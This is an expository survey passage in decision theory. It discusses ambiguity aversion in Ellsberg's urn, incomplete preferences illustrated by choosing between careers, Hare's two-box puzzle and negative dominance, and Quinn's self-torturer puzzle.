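Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a less extreme rule in 2005. A person first works out her chance of winning for each possible urn. She applies an increasing function φ to each of these chances, and then averages the results, weighting each by her probability for that urn:

V(f) = φ(chance of winning with urn 1) × P(urn 1) + φ(chance of winning with urn 2) × P(urn 2) + …

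If φ is concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply, a bet loses value when its chance of winning varies from urn to urn. Suppose that φ is the square root, and that she gives probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to two, one and no black balls. Then "black" is worth

¼√(2/3) + ½√(1/3) + ¼√0 = 0.493,

while "red" is worth √(1/3) = 0.577, because its chance of winning is the same with every urn.

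| Bet | Chance with two black balls | Chance with one black ball | Chance with no black balls | Maxmin value | Second-order value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.493 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.803 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 |

If she averaged the chances themselves, "black" would come to 1/3 and "red or yellow" to 2/3, and she would be indifferent in both choices. Taking square roots first makes her prefer the known odds in both. We can also work out how much she would give up to avoid ambiguity, since she finds "black" as good as a known chance of about 24%, and "red or yellow" as good as a known chance of about 64%.

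Under both rules, a mixture of two bets can be better than either bet alone. Suppose she tosses a fair coin and bets on black if heads and yellow if tails. Her chance of winning is 1/3, whatever the urn contains. Under maxmin, the bets on black and yellow are worth 0 each, but the toss is worth 1/3. Under the second-order rule, the bets are worth 0.493 each and the toss 0.577. So she prefers to toss a coin, as the mother did, but she does it to protect herself against an unfavorable mix of balls rather than to give two children equal chances.

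The second-order rule accounts for the choices with less pessimism than maxmin, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about missing evidence. It requires a precise probability for each possible urn, and if she can't justify a probability of 1/3 for black, it is hard to see how she could justify probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for the urns. Someone who accepts that complaint has more reason to use maxmin, despite its pessimism.

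### A chance as something worth having

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji seem to interpret φ as a dislike of missing information. Others interpret it as a failure to combine two layers of probability into one, which would make the choices a mistake. In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* (2015), Bradley proposes that people value chances for their own sake, and that φ measures how much.

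Bradley gives the example of a climber who enjoys a climb partly because it takes courage. She doesn't want to die, but a climb with no danger would be worth little to her, and a very dangerous one would be foolish. For her, the value of a climb doesn't fall in proportion to the chance of death. We also distinguish between having no lottery ticket and a losing one, or between succeeding against the odds and succeeding when success was almost certain. Bradley suggests that chances of a prize can have declining marginal utility, as money can. Going from no chance to a chance of 1/3 would then be worth more than going from 1/3 to 2/3, which would be worth more than going from 2/3 to certainty.

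If so, "$100" and "nothing" don't describe everything she cares about, and an outcome should also specify what her chance of winning was. Ordinary expected utility can then represent Ellsberg's choices. Suppose, for example, that winning adds 1 to her utility, and that having had a chance x of winning adds √x − x, whether or not she wins.

| Chance of winning | Utility if she wins | Utility if she loses |
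|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1.244 | 0.244 |
| 2/3 | 1.150 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 1 | impossible |

A bet with a known chance x then has an expected utility of x × 1 + (√x − x) = √x. Averaging this over the possible urns gives the second-order values above, but every step is now an ordinary expected utility calculation.

The sure-thing principle no longer applies, because the two bets in a pair don't have the same outcome when she draws a yellow ball. Suppose the urn contains two yellow balls and she draws one. Losing a bet on red is then worth 0.244 to her, because she had a 1/3 chance of winning, while losing a bet on black is worth 0, because she had no chance.

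As with the mother's toss, even a very slight concern for chances would produce Ellsberg's choices if the person choosing were otherwise indifferent between the options in each. But Savage's theory again requires preferences about impossible outcomes, such as winning a bet that had no chance of winning.

Bradley sees three possible responses to ambiguity aversion. We can call it irrational, reject Savage's theory, or reject von Neumann and Morgenstern's claim that the value of a chance is proportional to its size. He chooses the last. This doesn't commit him to rejecting their axioms, at least where there is only one prize. In that case, an agent who knows the odds prefers the better chance, whether we value a chance x of winning at x or at √x. The choice between x and √x affects how we rank her bets only when she doesn't know the odds.

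Bradley uses losses to argue that people care about the chances themselves, rather than simply disliking missing information. Suppose you lose $100, instead of winning it, if a named colour is drawn. You know as little about the urn as before, so if you dislike missing information, you should again choose the bet with known odds. Bradley cites three studies in which people preferred known odds for gains but unknown odds for losses, although he calls the evidence fairly sparse. This difference is unsurprising if people care about the chances themselves, because they can value chances of gains and losses differently.

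The same evidence makes it harder to call them rational. Suppose we give someone $100, then offer her a bet that takes it away if a red ball is drawn. She ends up with what "black or yellow" would have paid her. If the bet takes the money away on black instead, she ends up with what "red or yellow" would have paid. If she chooses "black or yellow" in Ellsberg's version but would rather risk losing on black than on red here, she has made opposite choices between the same final results. Bradley can represent her by letting the value of a chance depend on what she regards as her starting point, but it isn't clear why the wording should matter to her.

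In 2010 Larry Epstein raised another difficulty for the second-order rule. Suppose you bet on what the urn contains, not on the ball you draw from it. Somebody chose its contents by drawing a ball from an earlier urn, which also held one red ball and two others that were black or yellow. If that ball was red, the new urn got one black and one yellow ball; if black, two black balls; and if yellow, two yellow balls. You know as much about the contents as you knew about the colour of the ball in Ellsberg's problem, so it seems you should make the same choices. But Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's theory requires you to obey Savage's axioms when you bet on an urn's contents.

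They replied in 2012 that we should also consider what the earlier urn might have contained, and that their rule then gives Ellsberg's choices here too. Bradley finds this unconvincing. He thinks people should choose differently in the two problems, because the chances are not at stake when you are betting on what they are. This is plausible if the contents are just an unknown fact, but in Epstein's story they depend on a draw from an earlier urn. Your chance of winning depends on which result of that draw you bet on, so someone who values chances for their own sake should care about them here too.

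### Is this the best case for redescription?

Baccelli and Mongin, who found fault with redescription for both the polite guest and the Allais gambles, think it comes closest to succeeding with Ellsberg's urn. They favour a different version from Bradley's, in which each ball has a number. Ball 1 is red, while balls 2 and 3 may be black or yellow. You don't know the colours of balls 2 and 3 or which number you will draw. Baccelli and Mongin separate these two kinds of uncertainty by treating the possible colourings as the states, and what you get under each colouring as a smaller gamble on the number.

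This leads to the second-order rule. The person uses expected utility to value each smaller gamble, applies φ to each value, and then uses expected utility again to average over the colourings. Baccelli and Mongin like this rule partly because the sure-thing principle constrains preferences at each level instead of holding vacuously. Ellsberg's choices also follow from the theory for suitable functions, as we saw with square roots, and the departure from Savage is small. But if we count a colouring and a number together as one state, and sums of money as the outcomes, the person's choices still violate the sure-thing principle. The theory succeeds mostly by describing the states in a new way, combined with a new rule.

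In their earlier article, Mongin and Baccelli object that Bradley's version saves the sure-thing principle only by making it inapplicable. They also find it less natural than attaching to each payment the chance of drawing a ball of that colour from that urn. Under this alternative, when you draw a yellow ball from an urn with two yellow balls, the chance is 2/3 whichever bet you made. The two bets in each pair therefore again have the same outcome when the ball is yellow, and the preferences again violate the sure-thing principle.

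This alternative can't work because the chance of drawing a yellow ball depends only on the urn, so adding it to the outcomes can't distinguish two bets that pay the same in a given state. Bradley instead adds the chance of winning that the bet gave you, which depends on the bet as well as the urn. If the person cares about that chance, and not just about the contents of the urn, his description is the right one for her. It then represents her in sense (c), since the functions match her real reasons as well as her choices.

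Valuing chances won't do the same for someone who chooses "red" because she has no idea how likely black is, and Bradley doesn't claim that it will. *Decision Theory with a Human Face* holds that Bayesian theory is essentially correct for people who have reached a precise judgement about everything relevant to their decision, but that we are rarely in this position. Bradley thinks we can reach such judgements about Ellsberg's urn. But valuing chances doesn't help us with the cydophines, or with the country that may be building nuclear weapons, if we can't say how probable each chance is.

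### Turning down free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational means also accepting behaviour that most economists consider absurd, such as refusing free information or letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision. Both problems can be shown with the same urn.

Suppose a woman who follows the maxmin rule has to choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Someone has already drawn the ball and offers to tell her whether it is yellow before she chooses. An expected utility maximizer has no reason to refuse, because she can ignore what she hears. If the woman accepts and learns that the ball is yellow, she knows that both bets win. If she learns that it isn't, she is choosing between red and black. She updates every probability function in her set by Bayes's rule, and the probability of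 black now runs from 0 to 2/3, while the probability of red runs from 1/3 to 1. Red has the better worst case, so she bets on red.

So if she accepts the information, she will end up with a bet on "red or yellow", which she values beforehand at only 1/3. If she refuses it, she can choose "black or yellow", which she values at 2/3. She would therefore pay not to be told. The second-order rule has the same effect, but the difference is smaller. On hearing that the ball isn't yellow, she values red at 0.695 and black at 0.660, so she chooses red. She ends up with "red or yellow", worth 0.803 to her beforehand, instead of "black or yellow", worth 0.816.

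She could avoid this by deciding in advance to bet on black if the ball isn't yellow. But if her choice had been between plain "red" and plain "black", she would have bet on red after hearing the same news. The two cases differ only in what a yellow ball would have paid, and she now knows that the ball isn't yellow. Letting that payoff affect her choice looks much like caring about a sunk cost.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these results come from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The woman in the example objects to the information only because, once she has it, she will abandon the plan she now thinks best. If she could commit herself to "black or yellow", the information would not harm her.

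Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that similar worries apply to preferences for fairness. When the mother refuses to toss again, she too lets something that can no longer happen affect her choice. If that is reasonable, we can't dismiss the woman just because she considers what a yellow ball would have paid. But the mother has a reason for her choice, and the woman needs a reason for considering the yellow ball. She might say that she wanted a plan with known odds and that betting on black carries it out. This makes sense if she cares about the odds of her whole plan. It is less convincing if she only wanted to avoid relying on an unsupported guess, since she still has to bet on black without knowing how likely it is.

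Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that theories of ambiguity aversion lack a useful notion of updating, so the "beliefs" in these theories are not what economists usually mean by the word. The maxmin example gives this some support. Before she hears anything, the woman knows that the probability of red is exactly 1/3. After she learns that the ball isn't yellow, that probability could be anything from 1/3 to 1, so the information has made her less sure of the odds. With some sets of probability functions, she would also learn very slowly or not at all. Suppose she keeps drawing balls and putting them back, and sees 50 yellow balls, 25 red ones and no black ones. A function that initially gave probability 1 to one black and one yellow ball still does. If her set includes this function, the probability of black will still run from 0 to 1/3, although the evidence overwhelmingly favours two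 yellow balls.

She can drop such functions from her set, just as we would tell the deluded student to give some probability to being ordinary. But she then needs a principle for choosing which functions to keep, and she can't derive one from her ignorance alone. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories fail to explain Ellsberg's choices as rational responses to ambiguity. He proposes that a rational person should look for robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity. Which choices are robust depends on the context, so she may violate the usual conditions for consistent choice, as the polite guest did.

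In *The ambiguity aversion literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer a simpler explanation of Ellsberg's choices. In ordinary life, somebody who offers you a bet may have manipulated the odds, so it makes sense to be wary of unknown odds. They think people carry this habit into experiments where it doesn't belong. It could mislead them in Ellsberg's version with two urns, for example. If you can choose your colour after somebody has filled the urn with unknown odds, that person can't have stacked it against your choice, yet many people still prefer the urn with known odds.

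This may well explain some of the choices. But Gilboa and colleagues report that people often keep their preference for known odds even after someone has explained the sure-thing principle to them. And a person can trust the experimenter completely and still think she lacks the evidence for a probability, because she has no idea how many of the balls are black.

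## Two careers: options that cannot be ranked

People who avoid Ellsberg's unknown odds can still rank every bet, but some people can't rank their options even when they know exactly what each would bring. Suppose a woman can have a career in law or music. Law would give her money and security, while music would give her freedom and work she loves. After months of thought, she prefers neither. The law firm then raises its offer by £1,000 a year. She prefers this offer to the original one, but she still doesn't prefer it to music.

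This is the small-improvement argument against completeness, the axiom that, given any two options, a rational person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, trace the argument to Ronald de Sousa in 1974.

### Why she isn't indifferent

L is the legal career, M is the other career, and L+ is the legal career with better pay. If she were indifferent between L and M, each would be at least as good as the other. She prefers L+ to L, so by transitivity she would have to prefer L+ to M. She doesn't, so she isn't indifferent between L and M.

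No utility function fits her preferences either. She prefers neither L to M nor M to L, so u(L) and u(M) must be equal. But she prefers L+ to L, so u(L+) must be higher than u(L), and therefore higher than u(M). That would mean she prefers L+ to M, which she doesn't.

Someone who thinks preferences are only dispositions to choose might answer that she has to choose something. Suppose she sometimes chooses music and sometimes law, whether or not law comes with the raise, but always takes the raise when choosing between the two legal careers. If we count her as indifferent whenever she might choose either option, she is indifferent between L and M and between M and L+, yet prefers L+ to L. Her preferences are then complete but not transitive.

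Perhaps she simply ignores small differences, and prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than some threshold t. This would explain the three careers, but it fails if we add M+, a slightly better-paid career in music. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes people who prefer each improved item to its original but have no preference between either improved item and the other original. He calls their attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening". Since she prefers L+ to L and M+ to M, the two raises together must add more than 2t. Since she doesn't prefer L+ to M or M+ to L,

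u(L+) − u(M) ≤ t and u(M+) − u(L) ≤ t.

Adding these shows that the two raises together add at most 2t, which is a contradiction.

Philosophers disagree about what to call the relation between two such careers. Joseph Raz holds that they are incomparable, and Boot agrees. Ruth Chang holds that they can be "on a par", which she considers a fourth way of comparing things, alongside better, worse and equally good. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody writes instead of ambivalence, which he treats as a state of mind rather than a belief about how valuable the options are. Expected utility theory faces the same problem under any of these labels, because it assigns each option a real number, and two real numbers are either equal or one is larger.

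### Why more detail doesn't help

Redescription worked for the polite guest's case by splitting one outcome into two. The woman already distinguishes law from music, but she has no ranking of them, and splitting outcomes can't give her one.

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) describes a similar choice between life as an artist and life as a banker, and asks us to imagine both lives in full detail, with nothing left uncertain. Even then, neither life seems better, and an extra $1,000 in salary doesn't seem to change this. Describing the lives in more detail only adds outcomes, and completeness requires the agent to rank every pair of outcomes.

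We could force her choices to fit the theory by treating "music instead of L" and "music instead of L+" as different outcomes, and giving each the same utility as the legal career she turns down. She would then count as indifferent both times. But these utilities would match her choices without matching her reasons, because they imply that a raise for lawyers makes a musician's life better, which she doesn't believe.

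Uncertainty about how the careers would turn out doesn't explain the gap either. Expected utility theory gives each career a single number by averaging over all the ways it could go. If the two numbers were equal, the raise would break the tie.

### Two utility functions for one person

Von Neumann and Morgenstern already doubted that completeness was a suitable idealization. The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that, unlike the other axioms, "we find it hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He kept a single utility function but required only that if a person prefers A to B, A has the higher expected utility. A may also have the higher expected utility without her preferring it. For example, the function might assign 4 to both L and M and 4.15 to L+. However, we then can't tell from the numbers that she prefers L+ to L but not to M.

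A set of utility functions can also represent the missing rankings. In a multi-utility representation, A is at least as good as B if and only if A's expected utility is at least as high as B's on every function in the set. Suppose the woman's set has two functions, one giving more weight to money and the other to creative work.

| Career | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Law (L) | 5 | 3 |
| Law with the raise (L+) | 5.2 | 3.1 |
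| Music (M) | 3 | 5 |

L+ is higher than L on both functions, so she prefers L+ to L. Law is higher than music on u₁ and lower on u₂, with or without the raise, so she ranks neither legal career against music. A large enough raise would make her prefer law. For example, if every £1,000 adds 0.2 to u₁ and 0.1 to u₂, a raise of £20,000 brings law level with music on u₂ and puts it far ahead on u₁.

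Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a representation theorem of this kind in 2004. With finitely many outcomes, preferences over lotteries have a multi-utility representation if and only if they satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, and every lottery is at least as good as itself. Suppose a dream job has a utility of 10 on both functions and unemployment has 0. A gamble between them is as good as law on u₁ if the chance of the dream job is 0.5, and on u₂ if it is 0.3. For any chance between 0.3 and 0.5, she can't rank the gamble and law. The usual continuity axiom is too strong for her preferences because it would require some chance to make the two exactly equally good, and none does. The theorem requires only that if a gamble is at least as good as law for a series of chances that approach some value, it is also at least as good at that value.

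In 1995, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane developed a version for people who may also lack precise probabilities. Each member of the set is then a probability function paired with a utility function, and one act is better than another if it has the higher expected utility under every pair. The maxmin rule for imprecise probabilities instead ranks every bet by its lowest expected utility, so it can compare any two bets.

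### Is a set of functions still Bayesian?

This can reasonably be called an extension of Bayesian theory. It keeps independence, it still averages utilities using probabilities, and the original theory is the special case in which the set has one member. Whenever the woman prefers one option to another, every function in her set ranks it higher.

But if Bayesian decision theory is the claim that one probability function and one utility function can represent any rational person's preferences, then using a set to represent hers means giving up that claim. She has no single quantity to maximize. The set shows that she prefers neither career, but not which one to choose.

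It's also unclear whether the functions match anything in her mind. She may have no settled exchange rate between money and creative work, but that doesn't mean she has an exact set of possible rates. If a single precise rate is implausible, a set with precise boundaries may be too. Dorr and colleagues make this point about sets of probability functions. They argue that if the problem with a single probability is only that our words are vague, assuming that a set applies precisely doesn't help.

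Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, worries instead that independence and continuity may not be enough to guarantee that a suitable set exists. When there are infinitely many outcomes, the known theorems also need technical assumptions about how the outcomes are structured, and he doesn't find these well motivated as conditions on a person's preferences.

### Hare's two boxes

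The multi-utility approach has a consequence that some people who accept incomplete preferences reject. Doody illustrates it with a puzzle by Hare. You can't rank a skiing holiday against a beach holiday, and adding $20 to either one wouldn't change that. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which holiday voucher goes in which of two closed boxes, then adds $20 to the first box. You can take one box.

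| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | skiing and $20 | beach and $20 |
| Second | beach | skiing |

One argument for taking the first box is that each box gives you an even chance of skiing or the beach, and the first also gives you $20. The first box has the higher expected utility on every utility function that gives money some value, because its expected utility is ½u(skiing and $20) + ½u(beach and $20), and each term is higher than the corresponding term for the second box.

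The opposing argument is based on what the boxes actually contain. If the coin landed heads, you don't prefer skiing and $20 to the beach. If it landed tails, you don't prefer the beach and $20 to skiing. So you already know that you don't prefer the first box's contents to the second's. On this argument, rationality therefore doesn't require you to prefer the first box.

Doody shows that four plausible principles can't all be true if preferences may be incomplete:

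- Neutrality: if two options give you the same chances of the same outcomes, you should be indifferent between them.
- Strict dominance: if you prefer the outcome of A to the outcome of B in every state, you should prefer A.
- Sensitivity to sweetening: if you are indifferent between two options, then whatever you prefer to one of them you should also prefer to the other.
- Never worse: if there is no state in which you prefer the outcome of A to the outcome of B, you aren't required to prefer A.

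Neutrality requires you to be indifferent between the second box and the first box without the added $20. Strict dominance requires you to prefer the first box with the $20 to the first box without it. Sensitivity to sweetening then requires you to prefer the first box with the $20 to the second box, which contradicts the never-worse principle.

Hare, Ralf Bader and Wlodek Rabinowicz think you should take the money. Hare's reason is that anything you can say for the second box applies equally to the first, while the $20 favours only the first. Miriam Schoenfield, Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield disagree. Schoenfield objects that a theory goes beyond what we care about if it requires us to prefer the first box when we know that we don't prefer what is in it. Doody considers both neutrality and the never-worse principle contentious, because the best reason for accepting either is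 a reason for rejecting the other. Which state yields which outcome makes no difference if only the chances of the outcomes matter, but it can make a difference if it matters how your options actually compare.

The case for taking the money seems better. Suppose the coin had put the same holiday in both boxes, skiing on heads and the beach on tails. You should then obviously take the first box. Your chances of getting each holiday from each box are the same as in Hare's puzzle, and only the contents of the box you leave behind differ. The mother who tossed a coin for the treat had a reason to care about what would otherwise have happened, because it made her procedure fair, but you have no such reason in Hare's puzzle.

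### Apples, oranges and negative dominance

Lederman found a conflict that is harder to escape. It involves a principle he calls negative dominance, which is weaker than never worse. If you prefer one lottery to another, negative dominance requires you to prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. It lets you prefer Hare's first box, because the first box may contain skiing and $20, and you prefer that to skiing alone, which the second may contain.

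Lederman's example is a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. In the trade (4, −2), she gains four apples and loses two oranges. In (−2, 4), she loses two apples and gains four oranges. She can't rank either trade against (0, 0), which is keeping what she has. A coin toss between the two trades gives her, on average, one more apple and one more orange, a gain she would certainly like. But she prefers neither trade to what she has, so by negative dominance she doesn't prefer the toss either.

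We might conclude that she shouldn't value the toss by its average. But Lederman can derive the preference for the toss from independence and a more modest assumption, which is that she values gambles by their average when only one kind of fruit is at stake. His derivation runs as follows:

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is exactly as good as (0, 0). The same is true for oranges.
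2. By independence, it is just as good to toss a coin to decide which of these gambles to take. This gives her equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. We now improve two of the four outcomes. We add four oranges to (−4, 0) and four apples to (0, −4), which makes them (−4, 4) and (4, −4). By independence, the new lottery is better than (0, 0).
4. We can regroup the new lottery into two pairs. An even chance of (0, 4) or (−4, 4) is as good as (−2, 4), since only the number of apples varies. An even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2).
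5. By independence, an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2) is therefore better than (0, 0).

So she violates negative dominance. Lederman shows that the conflict remains under weaker assumptions that let each extra apple be worth less than the one before. But the conflict does depend on some assumption about gambles with one kind of fruit. Without one, her set could contain every utility function that never falls when she gets more fruit. One of these gives 1 to any outcome in which she loses no fruit and 0 to all others. On this function, the toss is worth 0 and keeping what she has is worth 1, so she wouldn't prefer the toss. But an even chance of gaining or losing four apples is then worth only ½, so it isn't exactly as good as (0, 0). Lederman thinks a rational person may, but need not, regard the two as equally good.

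One way out is to give up independence. Lederman constructs a theory that values a lottery by its average only if the person can rank all its possible outcomes against each other, and he proves that the theory is consistent with negative dominance. Strangely, in this theory the gamble on apples and the gamble on oranges are each exactly as good as (0, 0), but tossing a coin to decide between them isn't. Allais could explain violations of independence by saying that certainty matters, but Lederman doesn't see how that explanation could work here. He also hasn't found a formula for calculating values in his theory.

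The multi-utility approach keeps independence and gives up negative dominance. Suppose the woman with two career offers could also become a lawyer for an orchestra, a compromise worth 3.5 on both of her utility functions. She can't rank this job against law or music. But a coin toss between law and music is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 3 = 4 on both functions, so she prefers the toss to the orchestra job, even though she prefers neither career to that job. Before the toss, she can say that it offers more on average, however she weighs money against creative work.

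### Two people and one coin

Tarsney and colleagues use negative dominance to argue for completeness, this time about which outcomes are better rather than about one person's preferences. Suppose that neither an artist's life nor a banker's life is better than the other, and that this stays true if we improve the artist's life slightly. A coin toss will decide the lives of two people.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
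|---|---|---|
| 1 | one artist, one banker | the same, with the roles swapped |
| 2 | two artists with slightly improved lives | two bankers |

Under either lottery, each person has an even chance of being an artist or a banker. The artist's life is better in lottery 2, so both people have better prospects there, and lottery 2 seems better overall. But if the two lives are incomparable, no outcome of lottery 2 is better than any outcome of lottery 1, so by negative dominance, lottery 2 can't be better.

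This argument doesn't assume independence, so we can't answer it by rejecting independence as Lederman does. A defender of incomparability has to give up either negative dominance or the principle that better prospects for everyone are better overall. Some egalitarians reject that principle because it ignores how equal the outcomes will be, but their reason has nothing to do with incomparability.

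Tarsney and colleagues think it more natural to give up negative dominance, and they suggest a weaker replacement. Under this principle, lottery 2 can be better than lottery 1 only if, on every reasonable way of filling in the missing comparisons, some outcome of lottery 2 is better than some outcome of lottery 1. If we rank the artist's life at least as high as the banker's, two improved artists are better than one artist and one banker. If we rank the banker's life higher, two bankers are better. So the weaker principle allows lottery 2 to be better. It also allows the woman to prefer the toss to the orchestra job, since law is better than that job on u₁ and music is better on u₂.

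This reply seems adequate, at least when there are finitely many outcomes. Negative dominance is plausible mainly because we expect a better lottery to contain a better outcome, and the weaker principle explains that expectation without requiring us to identify the outcome.

### Vague preferences

Defenders of completeness can also attack the small-improvement argument directly. John Broome holds that it is vague which of two such careers is better. "Law is better than music" may be neither clearly true nor clearly false, just as a man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. It doesn't follow that neither career is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) likewise objects that the argument can't distinguish incomparable options from ones whose comparison is vague.

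Broome argues further that if comparisons are vague, then nothing is truly incomparable. Imagine that the legal salary rises a pound at a time, from a level where music is clearly better to one where law is. Suppose that over some middle range it is simply false that either is better. Just above this range, there should be borderline salaries, at which it is false that music is better but not quite false that law is. Under Broome's "collapsing principle", law is better in such a case. But then there are no borderline salaries, and a single pound changes law from incomparable with music to better than it. Such a sharp boundary is hard to believe in if betterness is vague, so Broome concludes that the whole middle range is vague.

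Gustafsson (2013) offers a counterexample to the collapsing principle but agrees that vagueness defeats the small-improvement argument. Chang replies that hard choices differ from borderline cases. Once we stipulate that the man with thinning hair counts as bald, we have nothing left to find out, but if we stipulate that law counts as better than music, we still face the question of how the two careers compare.

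It can also be unclear how big a difference has to be before one thing counts as, say, taller than another. Silk gives examples of this in *Comparative Vagueness*. But this kind of vagueness wouldn't explain the two careers, since we saw that no threshold for ignoring small differences can produce the woman's preferences.

Even if Broome's explanation is right, it defends expected utility theory less well than it seems to, because we would still need the whole set of utility functions to describe the woman. Suppose her preferences are complete but vague, so that u₁ represents her on one way of making them precise and u₂ represents her on another. Each way of making them precise gives her one utility function, but no particular function is definitely hers.

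### Preferences we don't know we have

Dorr and colleagues defend the bolder claim that everyone's preferences are complete, even irrational people's. In *The case for comparability* (2022), they argue that completeness is part of the logic of words such as "better" and "more". For example, if Grana Padano isn't as good as Parmesan, it seems to follow that Parmesan is better. This would be a bad inference if two cheeses could be incomparable. They therefore hold that if we can compare two things at all in some respect, either one ranks higher in that respect or they are equal in it.

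They also argue that preferring x to y is the same as liking x more than y, because it sounds incoherent to say that someone likes vanilla more than chocolate but doesn't prefer it. If the woman likes L+ more than L, she must then like L+ more than M or like M more than L, so she has at least one of the preferences she thinks she lacks. They suggest that we find this hard to believe because we assume we always know our own preferences. But it is often hard to tell which of two things we would rather have, and we can mistake not knowing for having no preference.

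Someone choosing a restaurant may have a preference they haven't discovered. This is less convincing for the careers, because the woman has thought about them for months, and it's unclear what she has failed to discover about herself. Even if a hidden preference completes her ranking, the theory won't help her decide, because she can't tell which career she prefers.

She might also object that by "prefer" she means "judge to be better". She can judge that L+ is better than L without having any opinion on how either compares with music. Dorr and colleagues answer that judging and preferring are different, since we can sensibly say we prefer vanilla without being sure it is better. That is fair for ice cream, but someone choosing between careers might well have no preference until she has judged which is better.

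Their argument also implies that nobody, however irrational, can prefer x to y and y to z without preferring x to z. Anyone who likes x more than y, and y more than z, likes x more than z, so the same holds for preferring if preferring is liking more. Dorr and colleagues accept this, but most decision theorists think that people sometimes have intransitive preferences and that decision theory should count such preferences as irrational. Dorr and colleagues advise anyone who can't believe that preferences are always complete to question the link between preferring and liking more, rather than the logic of "more".

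## The self-torturer: steps that are each worth taking and a total that is not

If preferring one thing to another is just liking it more, as Dorr and colleagues claim, then nobody's preferences can go in a circle. Philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes a man whose preferences seem to do that, and for ordinary reasons.

The man wears a portable device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he can either leave the dial alone or turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000. He can never turn it back down. Each week begins with a trial period in which he can compare any settings he likes, so he knows what he is choosing.

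He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he seems to have a good reason to take the money. But the highest settings are agonizing, and if he reached them he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0. Quinn thinks most of us are like the self-torturer in some way. For instance, we like to eat, but we also care about our appearance.

### Why no utility function fits him

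Let Sₖ be living with the dial at setting k and having received k payments. The man prefers S₁ to S₀, S₂ to S₁, and so on up to S₁₀₀₀, but he prefers S₀ to S₁₀₀₀. Nothing here is uncertain, so a utility function that fits him would have to satisfy

u(S₀) < u(S₁) < … < u(S₁₀₀₀) < u(S₀),

which would make u(S₀) less than itself.

His preferences among just three options also violate transitivity. He prefers S₁ to S₀ but doesn't prefer S₁₀₀₀ to S₀. So at some point on the dial, he prefers Sₖ to S₀ but doesn't prefer Sₖ₊₁ to S₀, even though he prefers Sₖ₊₁ to Sₖ.

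A set of utility functions could represent the preferences of the woman with two careers, but not those of the self-torturer. No function in the set could fall at any step, yet at least one would have to be lower at the top of the dial than at the bottom.

The circle can be much smaller. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes someone choosing between cups of coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and in those cases she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. Gustafsson argues that such preferences can lead a person to pay for something she could have kept for free.

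### Telling neighbours apart

The coffee drinker can distinguish the first two cups by comparing each with the third, which tastes different from the first but not from the second. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012) show that the man must be able to distinguish some adjacent settings on the dial in the same way. He can't tell setting 1 from 0, but he can tell 1,000 from 0, so there must be a first setting that he can tell from 0. Suppose it is 40. He can't tell 39 from 0, so 39 and 40 must differ, even though they seem identical when he compares them directly. Quinn wanted steps too small to detect even indirectly, but that is impossible if the two ends of the dial feel different.

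Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, use averages instead. In their version, the man tries the settings many times in various orders and describes each as "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. He then learns how often he used each description for each setting. Since he describes the two ends of the dial differently, the frequencies must change between some neighbouring settings. For example, he might always describe two neighbouring settings as either slightly or moderately painful, but say "moderately" 3.7% of the time at the lower setting and 4% of the time at the higher one. Arntzenius and McCarthy conclude that he should expect more pain at the higher setting.

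Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, and that his descriptions at other times don't show that he feels any difference now. But he will wear the device for the rest of his life. If the frequencies stay the same, over forty years this step would turn about 44 days of slight pain into moderate pain.

That is a real harm, but many people would accept it for $10,000. So these indirect comparisons show that some steps make his pain worse, but not that any step is a net loss. To show that, we have to add up the steps. If a utility function fits his preferences, and S₁₀₀₀ has a lower utility than S₀, then at least one of the thousand steps must be a net loss. This is sound arithmetic, but it assumes that a utility function fits him, which Quinn's example challenges. The indirect comparisons support this assumption only by removing one reason to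 doubt it, namely that no step seemed to make the pain worse.

Michael Huemer says in *The Self-Torturer*, a chapter of his book *Paradox Lost*, that an undetectable harm can outweigh a detectable benefit. Luke Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, finds this hard to accept for pain, which is bad only because it feels bad, and he leaves the problem of imperceptible steps unsolved. But the puzzle remains even if the man can just barely feel each step, because $10,000 still seems well worth the slight increase in pain.

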